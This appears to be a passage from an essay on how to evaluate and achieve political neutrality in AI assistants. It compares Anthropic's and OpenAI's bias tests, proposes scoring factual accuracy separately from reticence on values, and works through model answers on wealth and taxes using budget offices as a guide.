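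The Stochastic Parrot ran its own test with 36 mirror-image pairs and graders from outside Anthropic. One grader passed Sonnet 5.5 on all 36 pairs and Haiku 5.5 on 34, and the other passed each model on 35. These results are consistent with Anthropic's, but 36 pairs are too few to rule out much lower scores. The 95% confidence interval for 34 passes out of 36 goes down to 82%.

The same article shows why it helps to repeat a prompt. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna declined to write an email to a neighbor for the Republican side in 7 out of 10 attempts, and for the Democratic side in 1 out of 10. A test that tried each prompt once might have found that the model treated both sides the same, or that it refused one and helped the other.

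### OpenAI's five axes

OpenAI checks each answer for specific faults instead of comparing two answers. Its *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions: one neutral, one mildly slanted to each side, and one emotionally charged from each side. On wealth taxes, the charged liberal version might be "Why do we let greedy billionaires hoard money while children starve?" and the charged conservative one "Why do politicians want to steal what successful people built?"

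OpenAI's researchers wrote reference answers that illustrated the Model Spec's standard of objectivity, then used them to develop instructions for a grader, GPT-5 thinking. The grader scores each answer on five axes and gives an overall score from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. The examples in the table are invented.

| Axis | What the grader looks for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| User invalidation | Dismissing the user's viewpoint, beyond disagreeing about facts | Putting the user's phrase "fair share" in scare quotes |
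| User escalation | Amplifying the slant of the question | "Yes, they are robbing the rest of us." |
| Personal political expression | Presenting a political opinion as the model's own | "I think a wealth tax is only fair." |
| Asymmetric coverage | Emphasizing one legitimate view when the user didn't ask for one side | Four arguments against the tax and none for it |
| Political refusal | Declining to engage without a good reason | "I can't discuss tax policy." |

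The models did well on neutral and mildly slanted prompts and showed moderate bias on charged ones. Charged liberal prompts moved them more than charged conservative ones. Two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, had worst scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Even the reference answers didn't score zero. These results are from October 2025, and OpenAI's release notes show that it has since retired GPT-4o and both GPT-5 models from ChatGPT, in February 2026, and scheduled o3's retirement for August.

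OpenAI also applied the grader to a sample of real conversations and estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT's answers showed signs of political bias. Most of those answers had nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political answers is higher and more informative. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) found that about 5.75% of US conversations on Claude's consumer app touched on politics, public policy or social issues. If the same share of ChatGPT's answers did, 0.01% of all answers would be about one in 575 of the political ones, which is still a low rate.

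### True and false claims treated alike

Neither test measures whether an answer is true. If one user asks why the top 1%'s share of pretax income has risen since 1980 and another asks why it has fallen, an assistant that gives each user three confident paragraphs has treated them equally, and a grader looking for equal depth and engagement would have reason to pass the pair. The grader might fail an assistant that answers the first question and corrects the second, even though it treated the users differently because the second was wrong.

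If the grader penalizes a model for correcting false claims, a perfect score would suggest that the model leaves some of them uncorrected. Suppose 40 of the 1,350 pairs set a true claim against a false one, and the grader failed every pair in which the model corrected the false claim. A completely accurate model could then score no higher than about 97%. The real effect may be much smaller, since many of the tasks are persuasive essays, which the user knows will be one-sided, and a careful grader might allow for the correction. Anthropic has published its prompts and method, so researchers could count the pairs that contain a false claim and see how the grader handles them.

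An assistant can raise its score on the measure of opposing perspectives by following a settled claim with "however" and a counterargument, even a weak one. Koehler's experiments suggest that readers would then think experts were more divided than they are.

OpenAI's axes make some allowance for facts. A model can disagree with a user about facts without being marked down for user invalidation, and asymmetric coverage applies only to questions with several legitimate viewpoints. But the grader has to decide which questions those are, and no axis penalizes a calm, balanced answer with the wrong numbers. If an assistant wrongly said that estimates of Proposition 40's revenue ranged from $3 billion to $10 billion, then fairly summarized both sides, it could score close to zero for bias. The test also leaves out web search, which assistants often need for current tax rules.

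Anthropic separately tests whether Claude looks things up. In April 2026, Opus 4.7 searched the web for 92% of questions about the midterm elections, and Sonnet 4.6 did so for 95%. Searching makes an accurate answer more likely, but the test didn't measure whether the answers were right.

This gap matters because most people who ask about politics seem to want information, and a neutral tone is little help to them if the answer is false. Anthropic found that only about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. Users more often asked questions such as where a candidate stood on an issue.

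None of the studies of economic answers discussed earlier scored both accuracy about facts and reticence about values.

### A test that separates accuracy from reticence

A better test would score facts and values separately. Researchers could start with 40 settled claims about wealth and taxes. Half would be useful to supporters of higher taxes on the rich, such as the high concentration of wealth, and half to opponents, such as the finding that owners respond to wealth taxes. The assistant would get some questions that assume each claim is true and others that assume it is false. It would earn a point for asserting the claim and correcting the false assumption. Researchers would add 20 value questions, such as whether large inheritances are fair, and give a point for setting out the considerations without taking a side. The table shows how four imaginary assistants would score.

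| Assistant | Facts useful to supporters | Facts useful to opponents | Value questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers that people disagree | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| States the facts, then takes a side | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Hedges only on facts useful to opponents | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| States the facts and leaves values open | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

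The results for facts and values need to stay in separate columns. The second and third assistants both score 40 out of 60, but one gets the facts right and gives opinions on values, while the other slants the facts and gives no opinion on values. A developer would need to correct them in different ways.

Accuracy on a list of claims isn't enough, because people can deceive using only true facts, as Stray (2025) points out in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*. The test should also check whether a user's politics changes which facts they receive. Researchers could ask "Would owners avoid a wealth tax?" after an angry sentence about billionaires, then again after an angry sentence about politicians. The tone of the answers might differ, but both users should get the same estimates and caveats. OpenAI's five versions of each topic would work well for this if the researchers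 rewrote them to contain the same factual question.

Unsettled claims need a different standard, since the right answer is a range or a description of the disagreement. Researchers could use expert panels, asking an assistant how economists would vote on a new statement and comparing its answer with the Clark Center's poll result. An assistant that predicted an even split when 82% of the panel agreed would be creating a false balance, which the researchers could measure. They would have to use polls taken after the model's training and turn off web search, or the assistant might repeat the published result.

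The value questions should distinguish requested opinions from unsolicited ones. Anthropic's rule discourages only unsolicited opinions, so a test that deducted points for every opinion Claude gave would be stricter than the rule.

The hardest part would be agreeing on the list of settled claims, because researchers with a political slant could choose facts that suit them. Researchers could ask economists from the left and the right to review the list before testing any model, and keep only claims both groups accept. This would make the results harder to dismiss, but either group could remove an awkward fact by refusing to accept it. To limit that, the researchers could require reviewers to identify the evidence against any claim they reject, and publish the rejected claims with those reasons.

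## The three norms applied to six questions about wealth and taxes

Users' questions usually combine settled claims, disputed claims and values, so an assistant needs more than a list of settled claims to answer them. Budget analysts have answered questions like these for legislatures for decades, and their habits are a useful guide.

### Budget analysts and honest brokers

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates the cost of bills for both parties in the US Congress. It makes no recommendations because policy choices "inevitably involve value judgments that the agency does not and should not make" (Congressional Budget Office, 2026). It aims for estimates in the middle of the range of likely outcomes, and describes how it reached them and how uncertain they are. Its reports often set out several options with the benefits and drawbacks of each.

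The public policy professor Philip Joyce credits the Congressional Budget Office's influence partly to its first director, Alice Rivlin, who decided against making recommendations (Brookings, 2016). Its work still had political effects. A Brookings article on its 40th anniversary mentions analyses of President Carter's energy plan, President Reagan's budget and President Clinton's health plan, all of which upset political leaders. The OECD's *Principles for Independent Fiscal Institutions* distinguishes bipartisanship, which suggests a balance between parties, from nonpartisanship, which means an absence of political influence. An analyst could achieve a kind of balance by adjusting an estimate until both parties disliked it equally, but the estimate would be wrong.

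In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, the political scientist Roger Pielke calls an expert who clarifies or widens the available choices an "honest broker". The broker does this so that decision-makers can narrow the choices by their own preferences and values, according to a definition quoted in The New Atlantis' *Devaluing Science*. *Four idealized roles of science in policy and politics* (Pielke, 2012) gives the example of a visitor who wants somewhere to eat in your town. An honest broker would describe the range of restaurants, while an "issue advocate" would recommend one. A "science arbiter" would answer factual questions, such as which ones are open, and a "pure scientist" would stay out of the decision.

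Pielke accepts open advocacy as part of a healthy democracy. He objects to "stealth" advocates, who present their own preferences as science. An assistant that said research shows billionaires shouldn't exist would be a stealth advocate. He also thinks committees make the best honest brokers, because individuals have biases and rarely know everything relevant. An assistant can partly guard against these problems by showing where its sources disagree instead of combining them into one figure.

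In *Is the Office for Budget Responsibility anti-democratic?*, Merlo and Leung (2025) doubt that any forecaster is fully neutral, since choosing a model involves assumptions about how the economy works and what the state is for. They also warn that governments may stop considering policies whose effects are hard to measure. An assistant could make a similar mistake by giving three revenue estimates for a wealth tax and never mentioning billionaires' political influence, which is much harder to measure.

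Merlo and Leung still want experts to make the forecasts. They call experts' disagreements "thin" because the experts share a goal and disagree about how to reach it. Citizens' disagreements about justice are "thick" because citizens dispute the goal itself. Economists' disagreement about how much California's billionaire tax would have raised is thin, but a disagreement about whether anyone should own $1 billion is usually thick.

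### Six questions compared

In the table, neutrality means holding both sides to the same standard. Public reason means applying Rawls's rule strictly, as if the assistant were an official justifying a law. "Same" means the same as evidence-following.

| Question | Evidence-following | Neutrality | Public reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is US wealth more concentrated than in the 1980s? | Assert that it is, counting what people own minus debts. Report the smaller change if future Social Security benefits count as wealth. Leave open whether the rise is bad. | Same | Same |
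| Do income tax cuts pay for themselves? | Assert that they don't at recent US rates. Report economists' views on growth. Leave open whether a cut is worth its cost. | Same | Same, but omit disputed growth forecasts |
| How much would California's billionaire tax raise? | Assert that voters rejected it and that it would probably have raised tens of billions of dollars at first. Report the competing estimates. Leave open the long-run effect on the budget. | Same, explaining both camps' assumptions equally well | Assert that voters rejected it and that it would have raised some money at first. Omit disputed estimates. Leave open the amount. |
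| Do billionaires pay their fair share? | Assert what they pay, measured in more than one way. Report the main standards of fairness. Leave open which is right. | Same | Same figures. Report only standards that don't depend on religion or on billionaires' moral worth. Leave open the choice among them. |
| Should billionaires exist? | Assert corrections to false claims. Report the best arguments. Leave open the verdict, unless the arguments clearly favor one side. | Same corrections. Report all widely held views. Leave open the verdict. | Same corrections. Report only arguments that citizens of any religion could accept as relevant. Leave open the verdict. |
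| Most economists want incomes more equal, so is that settled? | Assert the survey result and that it doesn't settle the question. Report the economists' view as modest evidence. Leave open how equal incomes should be. | Same, but report the public's views too | Same, but report the reasons for and against instead of relying on the vote |

The norms lead to the most similar answers on the history of wealth concentration and on tax cuts, where the main claim is empirical and well supported. Their answers would differ if neutrality meant equal approval from both sides, because that standard can favor a misleading answer, as in the earlier example about top income shares. The dispute is over whether a true statement counts as favoring one side merely because it helps that side. Budget analysts assume it doesn't, since otherwise they could never publish an estimate that hurt a president's plan.

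On California's tax, the three norms lead to nearly the same answer when the assistant is informing a voter. Public reason leads to the least informative answer when it excludes disputed estimates, but it excludes them only when they are used to justify a law.

The state's official analysis, the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Proposition 40* (2026), shows how to be informative without giving a verdict. It explains that the analysts couldn't give a more precise revenue figure because nobody knew what billionaires would do to reduce their tax, and because much of their wealth depended on share prices. A voter could understand both reasons without knowing any economics.

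Public reason and neutrality differ most over whether billionaires should exist. Many people think that great wealth is sinful, or that those who earn it deserve it. Neutrality would have the assistant report these views because they are common. Strict public reason would leave them out because they rest on religion or judgments of moral worth, and it lets the assistant mention only reasons that people share. That rule is plausible for judges, but an assistant that followed it couldn't explain what many voters think.

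Evidence-following could differ from the other two norms on the same question. If the arguments against billion-dollar fortunes were much stronger and the assistant could tell, it would have a reason to say so, while a neutral assistant would still leave the question open. Since philosophers remain divided, an evidence-following assistant should currently leave it open too.

### Do income tax cuts pay for themselves?

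In this model answer and the two that follow, the left column read downwards is the whole answer.

| Sentence | Status |
|---|---|
| "Not at the tax rates the US has had in recent decades." | Asserted, because the claim is settled |
| "A cut can encourage people to work and invest more, but the extra tax from that growth usually replaces only a small part of the lost revenue." | Asserted, based on past budget analyses |
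| "A cut could pay for itself if the rate started high enough." | Asserted as a conditional claim |
| "Economists are less sure about growth. On one panel, 4 thought making the 2017 tax cuts permanent would measurably raise it, 20 thought it wouldn't and 17 were uncertain." | Reported |
| "Whether a cut is worth its cost depends partly on how much you value lower taxes compared with what the government would do with the money." | Left open |

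The "no" rests partly on unusually strong agreement among economists. In the Clark Center's *Tax Cuts Extension* poll, 39 of the 42 economists who responded agreed that making the 2017 cuts permanent would substantially increase deficits. None disagreed, two were uncertain and one had no opinion. In an earlier poll, the Clark Center asked whether cutting federal income tax rates would increase revenue within five years. No panelist agreed that it would, although Bengt Holmström of MIT called it "implausible, but not impossible".

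The claim about growth comes from the CBO. Its usual estimates allow for changes in behavior but hold the size of the economy fixed. When it has also estimated how major tax and spending changes would affect the economy, the effect of those economic changes on the budget has generally been small compared with the direct effect of the policy.

A recent study complicates the answer for top earners. *Exciting New Research on the Laffer Curve* (Mitchell, 2026), a post on an advocacy group's website, describes the study, which is by three economists at Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation. They concluded that the US is already very close to the tax rate that maximizes revenue, and that revenue changes little near that point. If so, a small cut in the top rate would cost the government little. But Mitchell complains that raising the rate would do a lot of damage "per dollar collected", which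 implies that a higher rate would still collect more. The answer is still "no", but the study is a reason to be careful about the size of the loss.

Users also need to understand the answer. The Congressional Budget Office's *Alice M. Rivlin, CBO's Founding Director* quotes a 1975 memo instructing staff to avoid jargon and explain concepts without talking down to readers. "The extra tax from that growth" therefore works better than "dynamic revenue feedback".

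### Do billionaires pay their fair share?

| Sentence | Status |
|---|---|
| "That depends on what you think people's taxes should be based on." | Asserted, to show that the question includes a value judgment |
| "California's billionaires paid about $4.1 billion in state income tax in 2025, or about 0.2% of their combined wealth." | Asserted as an estimate |
| "Much of that wealth is in shares, and income tax generally ignores a rise in their price until the owner sells." | Asserted |
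| "If you think people should pay according to what they own, 0.2% a year may look low." | Conditional |
| "If you think people should pay only on income they have received, you'd need to compare the tax with that income instead." | Conditional |
| "If you think governments may tax people only to pay for services that protect everyone, even a low percentage could be too much." | Conditional |

The answer leaves the choice between the three conditions to the user. The tax figures come from Fortune (2026), which attributes them to a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper. The figures leave out federal tax, so an assistant shouldn't present 0.2% as all the tax billionaires pay.

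An assistant could make the same person seem heavily taxed or barely taxed, without stating anything false, by choosing what to compare the tax with. Suppose the founder described earlier, who has a $1 million salary and $2 billion of shares that pay no dividends, pays $350,000 in income tax. The tax is 35% of the salary but only 0.0175% of the shares' value. If the shares gained 10% that year, the tax is about 0.17% of the salary and the gain combined.

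AlgorithmWatch's *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, a set of guidelines for people who use chatbots in public decisions, covers any use where a chatbot's selection, framing or emphasis might influence the decision. It tells users to consider, among other things, whose interests they treat as most important. Giving at least two comparisons helps a user notice that someone had to choose the comparison.

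### Most economists want incomes more equal, so is that settled?

| Sentence | Status |
|---|---|
| "The economists' agreement doesn't settle it." | Asserted |
| "In a 2020 survey of US economists, 65% agreed that US incomes should be more equal, and another 21% agreed with conditions." | Asserted as a fact about the survey |
| "Economists know a lot about what would make incomes more equal and what it would cost, but their training doesn't make them experts on fairness." | Asserted, though some philosophers would dispute it |
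| "Some may favor more equality because they expect it to help the economy, and you can check that against the evidence." | Asserted as a possibility, since the survey didn't collect reasons |
| "How much equality is worth having, and at what cost, depends on your values." | Left open |

Answering "is that settled?" with just "No" would be accurate, but a hurried reader might think the assistant opposed greater equality. With the longer opening, the assistant rejects only the inference from the survey.

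In *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?*, Dotson (2022) discusses a similar inference that Pielke calls the "linear model", in which agreement on the facts can or must produce agreement on policy. Dotson argues that this model makes people compete politically for the right to speak for scientific consensus, and that it usually discourages dissent. The user's question goes further, because it treats agreement among economists as if it settled a value claim.

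The norms are most likely to conflict over the sentence about training. Someone who thinks studying the consequences of inequality also improves moral judgment would give the economists' vote more weight. Under evidence-following, an assistant could accept this view as a reason to examine the economists' arguments, but it would still need to know what those arguments were.

### When a user presses for an opinion

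Suppose a user asks whether billionaires should exist, then replies to the assistant's answer, "Stop dodging. What do you think?" Pressing an assistant adds no evidence, so it shouldn't change what the assistant asserts.

Britain's official forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), works under a similar restriction. Under HM Treasury's *Charter for Budget Responsibility* (2026), it should not provide "normative commentary" on the merits of government policies. On its website, the OBR answers "No" to a question about whether it judges those policies to be sensible, then briefly explains its job. An assistant can be just as direct: "I don't take sides on that, because it depends on how you weigh equality against property rights. I can tell you which arguments on each side I find weakest."

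The assistant shouldn't decline to give its view on a settled claim, because that would make a finding look like a matter of opinion. If the user asks, "But do *you* think tax cuts pay for themselves?", it should still answer no.

Neutrality favors declining to give a verdict on the value question. Evidence-following permits a tentative view if the assistant labels it as tentative and gives its reasons. Public reason would require reasons that other citizens could accept. Stating an opinion openly is at least more honest than hiding it in the choice of facts.

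The audience matters too. The Legislative Analyst's Office makes budget recommendations to California's legislators, but state law requires it to give voters an impartial analysis of each ballot measure. Similarly, a senator's office could reasonably set up an assistant to recommend tax policies that fit the senator's stated goals. An assistant that millions of voters consult before a referendum has more reason to hold back from making recommendations.

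### When the question contains a false premise

A user might ask, "Now that Californians have decided the rich shouldn't pay more, why do people still want a wealth tax?" LAist's *Tax the rich — sometimes. California voters sent mixed signals with ballot measures* (2026) reports that the same voters rejected a tax on billionaires' assets and approved a tax on high incomes, so all three norms require the assistant to correct the premise. It should do so in one sentence, then explain why supporters still want a wealth tax, since that part of the question is reasonable.

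Other premises are uncertain rather than false. Reason (2026) cites the investor Chamath Palihapitiya's estimate that $1 trillion of billionaire wealth had left California before the tax's residency date. If a user treats this as a fact, the assistant could compare it with the Hoover economists' calculation, which implies that the six billionaires who publicly announced departures owned about $530 billion of taxable wealth. Palihapitiya's estimate could be right only if other billionaires took nearly as much with them unannounced. The assistant should therefore call the $1 trillion figure one investor's estimate and discuss the tax without relying on it.

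An assistant should correct mistakes that help the other side just as readily. If a user writes "Billionaires never actually move to avoid taxes, so why worry?", it can point to the Swiss and Scandinavian research showing that some wealthy people do.

### When a user asks for a one-sided essay

A student preparing for a debate may need an essay that argues only one side. Neutrality requires the assistant to write for either side with equal skill. Evidence-following allows the assistant to choose which arguments to include, since the user knows the essay is one-sided, but forbids it to invent facts or present estimates as certainties.

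An assistant writing an essay in favor of cutting income taxes could argue that people have a right to keep more of what they earn, that governments waste money, or that some extra growth is worth a larger deficit, but not that the cut would pay for itself. In an essay in favor of California's tax, it could cite $104 billion as one team's estimate, but couldn't say the state would definitely have received that much.

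Dotson describes a similar role, the political scientist Charles Lindblom's "thoughtful partisan". Such an analyst openly serves particular interests and values but doesn't have to be dishonest with data. Lindblom also wanted partisans to help opposing groups solve problems together. An assistant could do a little of this by adding a note after the essay that gives the strongest objection and the estimates the essay left out. To be neutral, it would have to do the same for users on the other side.

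Public reason matters here mainly if the user is an official or a candidate, so an essay for a church newsletter can rely entirely on the Gospels.

### When the user lives in another country

The OECD warns in its principles for budget offices that countries should not artificially copy models from abroad. Answers about taxes shouldn't be copied from one country to another either. "Not at recent US rates" doesn't answer a user whose government takes 80% of each extra dollar that top earners make. If the elasticity there is 0.25 and the top of the income distribution has the same shape as in the US example above, revenue peaks at a rate of about 73%, so cutting the rate slightly would raise revenue. The survey of economists is also less useful abroad, because its proposition was about incomes in the US.

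Neutrality can require different answers in different countries even when the evidence is the same, because the political sides differ. A flat 10% income tax would be a radical proposal in the US but is existing law in Bulgaria. Switzerland already has wealth taxes, so an answer to a Swiss user that treats them as an untested experiment would be both odd and slanted.

The available evidence also differs by country. The Office for Budget Responsibility explains that British law prevents it from considering alternative policies, so it can't assess opposition parties' manifestos. The CPB, an official Dutch institution, does assess them. A Dutch user comparing parties' tax plans can therefore get official estimates, while a British user has to rely on estimates from the parties or outside researchers. An assistant should tell the British user who produced each figure and whether that source supports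 a party.

If an assistant can't tell where a user lives, it should ask or say which country its answer describes. If it answers "Do the rich pay enough tax?" with American figures without saying they are American, the figures may be correct but for the wrong country.
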